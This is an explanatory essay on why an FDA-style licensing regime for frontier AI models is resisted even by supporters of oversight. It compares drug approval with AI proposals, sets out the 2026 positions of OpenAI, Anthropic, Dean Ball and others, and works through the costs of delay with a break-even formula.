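# Why an FDA-Style Approval Regime for Frontier AI Is Resisted Even by Supporters of Oversight

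## What drug approval involves and what an AI version would mean

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. An FDA-style approval regime for artificial intelligence would forbid a company to release a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable that exist) until a government agency had judged it safe. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2016. The idea reached Congress in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked senators for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence.

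Libertarian writers predictably opposed FDA-style approval for frontier AI almost as soon as it was proposed. Less predictably, people who want AI companies tested, audited or held to binding rules also oppose it. They object to a particular set of legal mechanisms, most of which come from drug regulation.

### One drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a molecule that may lower blood pressure first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, mainly for toxicity. Before giving the drug to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application, which includes the animal results, manufacturing details, a plan for each proposed study and data from any earlier research on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, reviewers have 30 days to review the application. They can delay or stop the study with a "clinical hold"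 if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators aren't qualified. Holds are rare, and the agency doesn't usually send written approval. According to UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*, the company waits out the 30 days and then starts the study.

Trials on people run in three phases. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug people can tolerate, using 20 to 100 volunteers, usually healthy ones, over several months. About 70 percent of drugs move on to phase 2, in which up to several hundred patients take the drug for several months to two years. About a third of those move on to phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and produces most of the safety data. Of the drugs that reach phase 3, 25 to 30 percent pass. Multiplying these FDA figures shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter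 human testing get through all three phases. About 77 drop out in the first two, before the company has anything to submit for approval.

For decades, the FDA's standard for phase 3 evidence was two rigorous trials. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the new default would be one trial plus confirming evidence, such as animal models or results from related drugs. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad a senior deputy. They needed no new law, because Congress had allowed approval on a single trial since 1997. Draft guidance followed, and *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes how it turns the old exception into the normal case. Whoever runs the agency can therefore largely decide how much evidence a drug needs.

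After finishing its trials, the company files a new drug application containing every study, including those done abroad, along with the proposed label and safety updates. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it refuses, it must give reasons, which the applicant may dispute. If it accepts, it aims to finish the review within ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one with priority status (Pharmacy Times, 2025). The FDA accepts such goals under a 1992 law, in exchange for fees that drug companies pay towards the cost of review.

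During those months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their part of the file, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld data. The agency may also consult a committee of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. A senior official makes the decision. If the agency does not approve the drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that gives the reasons. The company can then meet the officials, ask for a hearing, fix and resubmit the application, file a formal appeal, or give up.

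Every approved drug has side effects, so the FDA uses "safe" to mean that a drug's benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Because even a large trial misses rare harms, the agency keeps collecting reports of injuries after the drug is on sale, and it can require more trials, change the label, or withdraw the product.

### What makes this approval and not just testing

The section of the U.S. Code titled *New drugs* forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Sale is therefore illegal by default, which sets drugs apart from many other products that are tested. The same section requires the maker to submit full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. This puts the burden of proof on the maker, so an official who doubts a drug doesn't have to show that it hurts people.

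The agency also decides which tests count. Companies have a good deal of freedom in designing trials and may ignore the agency's suggestions, but a company that does so risks spending years on a study that reviewers will not accept. The agency can also refuse to approve a drug.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a further activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead with all or part of that activity. This definition excludes testing requirements under which no one can refuse permission based on the results, as well as permits that officials grant without evidence.

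Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two halves also strengthen each other. A firm follows the agency's testing rules because it cannot win approval without the results. It tests more than it would choose to, since the regulator's bar for launching a product is likely to be higher than its own. And because a drug company earns most from its newest products, even a rich one has reason to stay on good terms with the regulators who will judge its next application. As a result, most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments before the decision rather than the decision itself.

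The FDA has less control over a drug once it is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

That contrast is a large part of why people want AI to require approval before release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which takes no side on whether AI needs a new agency, calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies have the strongest reason to comply when they need permission. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky makes the fuller case in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema*. She argues that companies in a race will put speed before safety unless the law makes all of them test, and that nobody can recall a released model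 the way a manufacturer recalls a drug. Her central example is thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept off the American market in the early 1960s because the company had not shown it to be safe. In other countries, it left at least 10,000 children with severe physical defects.

### The same gate for a frontier model

A developer's application would presumably be a file of test results and documents about one model. In his 2023 testimony, Altman called for audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can replicate itself. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, develops the analogy further. It asks for documentation of the model and its training data, an evaluation of the model's capabilities, a risk assessment and a third-party audit, and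 suggests trial use under real-world conditions.

It is hard to define what counts as "one model", though. A drug company has to show that the product it will sell is the product it tested, and the molecule stays the same. But an AI model's developer or customers can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or build it into software that lets it use tools and act in several steps. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risk. The law would have to specify which changes need a new application. Strict rules would delay routine updates, while under lax rules the model people use could differ from the one the agency approved.

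A regulator could require approval before a company trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it to the public. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator could judge only plans and security. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that the AI Now Institute quotes, described a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely "and potentially to develop it as well". The Ada Lovelace Institute would have developers notify the regulator of large training runs and seek approval just before the model reaches the market.

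The argument for requiring approval before release is that an unreleased model can do harm in ways that an unapproved drug on a shelf cannot. A thief can copy the model's file, and a company can use the model on its own projects without ever selling it. The Ada Lovelace Institute offers a sensible test, which is to place the gate late enough that the risk is identifiable but early enough that it has not yet spread. For misuse by the public, that means a gate at release. But release is too late to prevent theft, or damage a model does while its developer is still working with it, so a regime that copied the drug gate exactly would miss those risks.

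Who would receive the application is even less settled. Altman wanted a new agency. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests one regulator for the underlying models, with existing agencies reviewing uses in their own fields. To indicate the scale, it notes that the FDA had about 18,000 staff in 2022 and a budget of $8 billion in 2023. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, found no US agency with the position or resources even to audit AI systems, and advised against setting up a single super-agency to fill the gap.

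The approval standard is the hardest part of the FDA's process to apply to AI. The FDA asks whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated use in a stated group of patients, and a general-purpose model has no stated use. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks the FDA's approach translates best to applications. A company that sells a model to read chest X-rays can say what the product is for, and a reviewer can check whether it does that. For the underlying model, an agency would need to list the possible harms in advance, which the institute considers potentially intractable.

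A regulator could instead ignore benefit and refuse any model that crosses a fixed threshold of dangerous capability, which is roughly what Altman's tests would do. In one respect, this standard is stricter than the FDA's. The FDA can approve a drug with severe side effects because the disease is worse, but a regulator applying only a capability limit would have to keep a failing model off the market however much good it might do. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, wants developers to supply evidence of benefit too, arguing that risks can't be weighed against benefits nobody has measured.

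Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not yet exist in AI, but they do not rule it out. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. The 1906 law let the government act against products already on the market but gave it no veto over therapeutic drugs. Review before sale began in 1938, and drugmakers did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962.

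### From published plans to a licence

A government that wants some control over frontier models has several options short of all this. They form a rough ladder:

| Rung | What happens before a release | Can the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | The developer tells the public how it checks for dangers and what it will do if it finds them | No |
| Voluntary testing | The developer lets a government body test the model, and is free to decline | No |
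| Compulsory testing without a veto | The law requires tests, and may require the developer to report the results | No |
| Emergency power to block | The developer may release unless officials find a grave danger and order a halt | Yes, if officials act |
| A licence for every release | The developer submits its evidence and waits for permission | Yes, even by doing nothing |

Real rules do not always fit neatly into one category. Guha and colleagues sort proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, but stress that these easily overlap. An audit, for instance, can be used to inform the public or to decide whether a developer gets or keeps a licence. Some rules have still fit a single category. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, and this duty did not depend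 on the government approving the model.

Most government testing of frontier models is on the second rung, including the work of the two bodies that matter most in this debate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models under agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government unit that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by voluntary arrangement. Both do pre-release testing, in which someone outside the developer examines a model before the public can use it. Neither is a licensing authority. Javorsky objected to this in the British case because an institute without the power to audit depends on the consent of the companies it examines. The voluntary access that Executive Order 14409 set up in the United States in June 2026, for up to 30 days before a release, is on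 the same rung.

The sharpest divide among these forms of oversight is between an emergency power to stop releases and a licence, because the default changes. A release goes ahead under an emergency power unless officials find a reason to stop it, whereas a licence requires their approval first. A slow or understaffed agency therefore lets models through under an emergency power but holds them back under a licence. Drug law uses both defaults. A company may begin human trials if the FDA does not object within 30 days, but it may not sell a drug until the FDA approves it. A voluntary scheme can also become de facto approval, working like a licence without any change in the law, if developers stop releasing models that the testers have not cleared.

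## Who supports oversight but opposes approval, and what the public wants

Dean Ball wants outside auditors inside AI companies, but he does not want the government to license the companies' models. He spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast about AI, he called himself a "regulation sceptic" and said a model was unlikely to turn against humanity by itself. He took misuse more seriously. He mocked the argument that the law already makes a terrorist liable for a pandemic, saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. But he feared that early rules would lock in a bad arrangement.

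### Audits without a licence

In June 2026, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Ball proposed his alternative in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Congress would copy the state laws that already make frontier developers publish their safety plans, and private auditors would check that developers follow those plans. He argued that the order, though officially voluntary, had created a licensing regime in which nobody, including officials, could say what a company had to prove. But he called officials' security concerns serious, and regretted not having argued harder inside government against the people who dismissed them.

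His opposition to licensing is narrower than it sounds. He lists several ways to give audits some force, including requiring the largest labs to hold an auditor's certificate "in order to participate in the AI field". That would be a licence for the company, though not for each model. He also lists milder options, such as protecting certified labs from some lawsuits.

Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, soon after publishing the essay, and he has a tie to Fathom, an organisation that supports the kind of private auditor he recommends. He disclosed both. He says he started writing about such auditors 18 months earlier, so the new job probably doesn't explain the idea. But the idea suits OpenAI, which by then was also asking for outside assessment without a government veto.

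### OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the Senate to create a licensing agency. When he returned in May 2025, a different party held power, and senators wanted to know how licensing would help the United States win a global AI race. Altman told them that prior government approval would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

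OpenAI's plan of 2 June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, falls between those two answers. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment to do so. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline fixed in law, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the public rather than the developer would bear the risk of a slow agency.

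By September OpenAI was pressing harder for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of the four. But he referred Congress back to the June plan, which gives the evaluator no veto.

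In October, by contrast, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits, and described OpenAI's approach as lighter-touch, as The Business Times reported in *'Should accept some bad things happening'*. A Chinese summary of the same interview, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), reports that he wanted limits and testing requirements at the frontier but rejected licences for models a generation or two behind it, even if some harm followed. That view is compatible with licensing the newest models, although Altman did not propose it.

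Then on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, as under approval regulation, but no regulator would be involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two men did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want other labs bound by the same limits. It said that its pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

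### The power Anthropic would accept

Anthropic spent 2025 supporting laws that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and that a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. He changed his mind in 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The essay, published on 10 June, argues that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards.

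Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. He also mentions drugs as a comparable product, but he complains at length in the same essay that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years over a new medicine and will not cope with the number of drugs AI will produce.

The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) released alongside the essay stops short of requiring the kind of certificate that an aircraft maker needs before airlines can fly its new design. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, and automated AI research that could make the other three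 worse. They would publish the results, and an independent evaluator would regularly review their assessment of the risks.

A government agency could then act in four cases:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent enough, or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

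The agency could fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use. But developers would not need approval before deploying a model. This goes further than requiring companies to publish their plans but stops short of licensing, since officials could block releases only under certain conditions.

Anthropic also offers ways to tighten those limits. One would make the agency go to court for each remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, so officials could do nothing if the developer and a qualified evaluator both thought a model safe. This would rule out the kind of judgement Frances Kelsey made when she held back thalidomide based on her own reading of the company's evidence. Anthropic presents all of this as a set of options and says lawmakers could begin with something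 lighter. Amodei is firmer than his company's framework and says outright that the government should have the power to block models.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei answered in August that he wanted rules that slow the biggest companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to *Шефът на OpenAI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The proposal's thresholds support his claim about start-ups, because a small firm would fall below them, but they give little indication of whether the rules would help Anthropic against rivals of its own size.

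Altman has made OpenAI and Anthropic sound further apart than their documents suggest. In the October interview he objected to the view that a single lab in San Francisco should hold the technology and hand out its benefits. Anthropic replied that its regulatory proposals concern only the most powerful models. OpenAI's proposals have the same scope. The two June plans differ on whether the government may stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup* also singles out this question and calls Anthropic's answer "sharply different".

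Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, would accept more than Anthropic asks for, though with less enthusiasm. In the spring of 2026, he wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that requiring permission before release would be good, and eventually necessary, if the rule covered only the leading labs' largest models and had formal procedures that were hard to abuse. He expected the government to build something worse. He also granted that every argument against such a regime still applies, including that it would slow the spread of benefits and reward companies with connections. He doesn't dispute Ball's objections, but thinks the danger has grown large enough to outweigh them if the rules are narrow. He also welcomed OpenAI's plan, which has no veto, writing in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that it far exceeded his expectations.

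### Opponents of regulation, and supporters of approval

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, uses many of the same arguments as Ball. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he says that approval would delay releases, invite political meddling and burden American firms while foreign ones carried on. Yet he also wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models. Since opponents of regulation can also favour government tests, a better way to tell them from supporters of oversight is to ask what happens when a company refuses. Castro prefers collaboration with willing companies to compliance duties and penalties, whereas Ball would keep disclosure compulsory.

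The Abundance Institute, which campaigns against what it sees as barriers to new technology, takes roughly Castro's position. When newspapers reported in the spring that the White House might review models before release, it warned that pre-approval would raise barriers to entry and give power to regulators, though it wanted Congress to pass a national framework of some kind. The two camps can share a proposal as long as participation is voluntary. Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Institute who also has a post at the libertarian Cato Institute, worked with Ball on a plan for voluntary CAISI testing, which they discussed in May in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026).

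Some opponents of approval don't support even that much oversight. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's adviser on AI, lobbied the president in May against a voluntary testing order. According to a Politico report relayed by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks argued that the tests would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Ball made the same argument about licensing a month later but wanted binding audits in place of the order, whereas Sacks, as Kahn describes him, thinks any federal regulation will harm American innovation.

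Others want approval itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, favours a body like the FDA. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter.

| Position in 2026 | Can a company refuse outside checks? | Can the government stop a release? |
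|---|---|---|
| Sacks | He opposed even voluntary tests | No |
| Castro | Yes | No |
| Ball | No, if Congress requires audits | Not model by model, but a lab might need a certificate |
| OpenAI, June plan | No | No |
| Anthropic, June framework | No | Yes, after one of four listed violations |
| Mowshowitz | No, for the largest models | Yes, by withholding permission |
| Humans First letter | No | Yes, by withholding approval |

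Supporters of oversight resist approval to different degrees. Ball rejects having the government decide on each model, as did OpenAI in June 2026. Anthropic accepts that officials may block a model but would not make companies wait for approval. Mowshowitz would make them wait, though he dislikes the drawbacks.

### What voters told pollsters

On 22 May 2026, the day after Trump put off signing the voluntary testing order, the Future of Life Institute, a safety group concerned that AI could threaten human survival, released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79 percent of respondents favoured government safety testing of models before release, and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. If everyone answered both questions, at least 66 percent supported both.

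These are large majorities in a party that people usually assume is hostile to regulation, as Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, pointed out. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and it published the results at a time that helped its case. Kahn's article doesn't give the sample size or the full wording of the questions, and it doesn't mention any cost or delay that respondents had to weigh. It would be a mistake to treat 87 percent as a measure of support for an FDA-style regime.

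The questions, as described, give another reason for caution. Nearly everyone in this debate wants some form of testing before release, so both Castro and Anthropic could answer yes to the first question. The second goes further, and a voter who said yes to it disagrees with OpenAI's June plan. But it describes a model that poses a threat, and a reviewer would have to find out whether a model does. Respondents did not have to think about wrongful refusal, the error of holding back a model that would have done more good than harm. That may be why blocking was more popular than testing.

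Neither question distinguishes a power to stop a dangerous release from a ban on every release until an agency approves it. Kahn also writes that poll after poll shows most Americans fear what AI will do to jobs and worry about its effects on education and children's mental health. A safety review of a frontier model would not address most of those worries.

A more useful survey would describe a specific delay. Pollsters could ask half the sample whether the government should hold back a model for three months of tests if the model would help doctors or let companies repair their software sooner, and ask the other half the same question without the delay. The difference in their answers would show how much support for approval depends on people assuming it has no downsides. It still wouldn't show whether an agency could tell a dangerous model from a safe one in three months, which voters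 can't be expected to know.

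## The economic argument: what waiting costs and what it prevents

Whether a three-month hold on a model is worthwhile depends on what people lose in those months and what the tests would catch. A reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by blocking or needlessly delaying a good one. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, because demanding more proof stops more good products as well as more bad ones.

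### Why reviewers tend to wait too long

When a regulator wrongly approves a product, reporters can find the victims and the official who signed the decision, but people hurt by a wrongful refusal may never learn that the product would have helped them. If the public blames officials for bad approvals but seldom for needless delays, officials will demand more proof than the public interest requires.

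Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a harmful model would do exactly as much damage as a good one would do good. An official who weighed both errors equally would approve any model more likely to be good than harmful. Now suppose a bad approval hurts the official ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, through hearings and bad press. That official will approve only if the chance of harm is below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Further study also protects the official, while other people are harmed by the delay.

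Opponents of AI approval rely heavily on the economic argument. Out of Control's newsletter essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that nobody blames the FDA for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died while good drugs waited. But the same essay mentions that more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the agency in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS treatments. The harm from a refusal goes unnoticed only while the people it hurts are scattered or unaware. A company waiting for approval of an AI model knows what each day costs it, and it can afford lobbyists. An AI agency might therefore face more pressure to approve than the FDA does, at least until something goes badly wrong.

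The FDA's standard is not too strict for every drug. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the risk of approving an ineffective drug against the risk of rejecting an effective one for different diseases. In the working-paper version, they found the usual statistical threshold much too strict for pancreatic cancer but too lax for prostate cancer.

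### When a review pays for itself

A review before release is worth its cost when

p × q × H > d × B + C

Here p is the chance that a model has a severe flaw, q is the chance that the review catches it, and H is the harm, in dollars, if the flawed model is released. On the other side, d is the delay in weeks, B is the benefit people lose each week of delay, and C is the cost of the review itself.

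Without a review, the expected harm is p × H. With one, harm occurs only if the reviewers miss the flaw, so the expected harm falls to p × (1 − q) × H. The review therefore reduces expected harm by p × q × H.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's benefits are worth $200 million a week, and that a review takes four weeks and costs $20 million. The total cost is $820 million per model. If one model in a hundred has a severe flaw and reviewers catch half of those flaws, the review prevents one disaster in every 200 models. To justify reviewing all 200, that disaster would have to cost at least $164 billion.

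| Illustrative case | Cost of each review | Chance that it prevents the harm | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks, 1% of models flawed | $820 million | 0.5% | $164 billion |
| 52 weeks, 1% of models flawed | $10.4 billion | 0.5% | About $2.1 trillion |
| Four weeks, 10% of models flawed | $820 million | 5% | $16.4 billion |

The cost of the review itself hardly matters. Doubling it to $40 million raises the break-even harm in the four-week, 1 percent case by only $4 billion. Delay matters far more, so supporters of approval have good reason to want fast reviews. The table also shows why reasonable people disagree. Someone who thinks one model in ten is dangerously flawed, rather than one in a hundred, can justify the same review to prevent a disaster a tenth as large. People who think AI could kill everyone will accept almost any delay, provided the tests have some chance of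 working.

If tests can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, no review is worth conducting, however large the harm, and the only choice left is to release everything or nothing. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches a similar result using signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a warning must be before acting on it. In his model, a regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the technology if the loss from blocking is comparatively small, allow it if that loss is comparatively large, and wait and monitor in between. But if the science can't distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, this middle range disappears, and the regulator chooses whichever error has the smaller expected loss.

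Regulators can explore the middle range with a "sandbox", a closely watched trial that is limited in length and scale to keep possible losses small while they learn. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit many AI products but not general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly identify the losses from either error. For the same reason, the break-even formula can't prove that a review is worthwhile, but it shows how large a harm a supporter has to believe in.

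### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every week's benefits as lost for good. Some are lost, since a model that arrives four weeks late can't help a patient who died in the third week. But many benefits come later instead. Suppose the model would produce $200 million of benefits a week for a year, and the review moved that whole year back by four weeks. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the wait would cost about $40 million instead of $800 million, and the break-even harm would fall from $164 billion to $12 billion. In this example, whether benefits are lost or delayed affects the break-even harm slightly more than whether one model in a hundred or one in ten is flawed.

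The history of electricity suggests that many of the benefits of a general-purpose technology take years to arrive. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate's banking committee, described how factories built around a central engine gained most from electric power only after their owners had learned to reorganise production. If AI follows that pattern, the first four weeks after a release are worth less than average weeks. Waiting could still cause large losses if it also delayed the reorganisation. Ball argues that people discover what a general-purpose technology is good for by using it, so they will discover less with a model that only a few companies can use.

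The weekly benefit is also hard to define. It should be the model's advantage over what people already have, which may be small if last month's model can do most of the same tasks.

Wrongful refusals push the break-even harm back up. The formula assumes that reviewers delay good models but never reject them. If they rejected 2 percent of good models, each worth $10.4 billion over its year of use, the expected cost of a review would rise by roughly $200 million. The break-even harm in the four-week, 1 percent case would then be a little over $200 billion.

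The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for review. An agency can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall a copied model or bring back the victims of an epidemic. When officials can undo only one of two possible mistakes, waiting to learn more has value. The formula also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. Few governments would be indifferent between the two. Aversion to large losses is also one reason people buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout.

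### A frontier model's few months of high earnings

Developers' more immediate objection to delay is lost revenue. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that labs spend enormous sums training a frontier model and recover much of the money in the few months before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. Each week of delay therefore cuts into the period when the model earns most. Independent estimates support his claim that this period is short.

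*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) uses press reports to estimate the finances of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model for 18 weeks, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Over those weeks the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to serve its users. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. By this measure GPT-5 didn't pay for itself, even without a government review. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

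At that rate, losing 30 days would have cost OpenAI nearly half a billion dollars in gross profit. The loss would probably have been smaller, because the $6 billion covers everything OpenAI sold, and the company would have kept selling its older models. Sevilla and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI, also stress that research costs cannot be cleanly assigned to one model.

Drugs earn money for much longer. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and testing uses up a good part of that, so the table below is based on an assumed ten years of protected sales.

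| Product | Time on the market | Share taken by a 30-day wait | Share taken by a ten-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as OpenAI's leading model | 18 weeks | 24% | More than all of it |
| A model that lasts 10 to 15 months | 10 to 15 months | 7% to 10% | 67% to 100% |
| A drug with ten years of protected sales | 10 years | 0.8% | 8% |

The lifespan of 10 to 15 months comes from Out of Control, which contrasts it with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. That contrast is misleading because it compares a model's time on the market with a drug's time in development. The fairer comparison in the table still supports the essay's point, since a review as long as the FDA's ten-month target for an ordinary drug could outlast a model's time at the frontier.

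A 30-day wait is easier to defend. The period of high earnings ends when a better model arrives, and if every lab must wait 30 days, the better model also arrives 30 days later, so the period moves without getting shorter. Ball's argument is strongest against uneven delays, such as when one lab waits a week and its rival waits three months, or when a foreign competitor doesn't wait at all. It also applies to delays with no known end, the kind he was complaining about. He pointed out that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred or so companies that the government has picked.

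Even a real loss to the lab may not be a loss to society. If customers buy from a competitor instead, the money goes to another company and the customers get much the same service. The formula should count only the benefits that customers go without.

A regulator could also start its review before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to notify the government before large training runs, later to submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually to get approval before they begin. Since developers already plan these runs at length, officials could do some of their work during the planning and add little delay at release. But they would be judging a model that didn't exist yet and would probably miss more flaws. Earlier review would therefore reduce d in the formula, but would probably reduce q too.

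### Whether approval protects the largest firms

A small company has to prepare much the same application as a large one. A $20 million application would cost 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Delay is also harder on the small company. A large developer has other products to sell while it waits, whereas a start-up with one product has to pay its staff out of savings.

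The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, describes the fixed costs of legal review and documentation as a barrier to entry. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies this argument to AI, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb approval costs much more easily than start-ups could. It also suggests that Altman's 2023 Senate testimony surprised economists less than it surprised most people.

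Much of this objection disappears if the rule covers only the largest developers. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would exempt smaller companies. For a company just over the framework's $500 million revenue threshold, a $20 million application would cost about 4 percent of a year's AI revenue, a noticeable but affordable expense. University labs and most start-ups would not have to file, though start-ups that build products on a large lab's model would still have to wait for that model to be approved.

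The remaining problem is keeping the threshold in the right place. Early rules based it on the computing power used in a model's initial training, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives as an example of how a threshold can go wrong. Developers now get more of a model's ability from later training and from the computing power it uses while answering. The same paper warns that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field despite poor scores on general tests. Ball adds that a capability requiring vast computing resources today will require much less within 6 to 18 months.

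A threshold based on company size spares small firms the approval process, but because of these changes it will eventually exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. Basing the threshold on capability instead would cover that model but bring small firms back into the process. Exempting small firms makes sense as long as only the largest labs can build the most dangerous models, and becomes riskier as the cost of building them falls.

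### Why the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell raise different objections. They find that AI lacks much of what makes approval workable for drugs.

One requirement is a well-defined product. A definition establishes when a company needs to apply and lets regulators combine evidence. Thousands of patients who take the same molecule or have the same hip implant provide thousands of comparable observations. If customers keep modifying a model, a report of harm from one version may be weak evidence about another.

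*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a draft marked as preliminary, shows that the legal definition of frontier models can cause wrongful approvals in two ways. A definition that is too narrow lets dangerous models escape review, while one that is too broad makes the agency spread its attention over so many models that it misses more of the dangerous ones. A broader definition can therefore make the public less safe as well as cost more.

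Regulators also need to know what they are looking for. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have long experience measuring that damage and estimating how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two ways AI is harder to assess. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible harms but can't assign probabilities to them, so nobody can defend a value for p in the break-even formula. Under deep ambiguity, they can't even complete the list, so H leaves out harms nobody has imagined.

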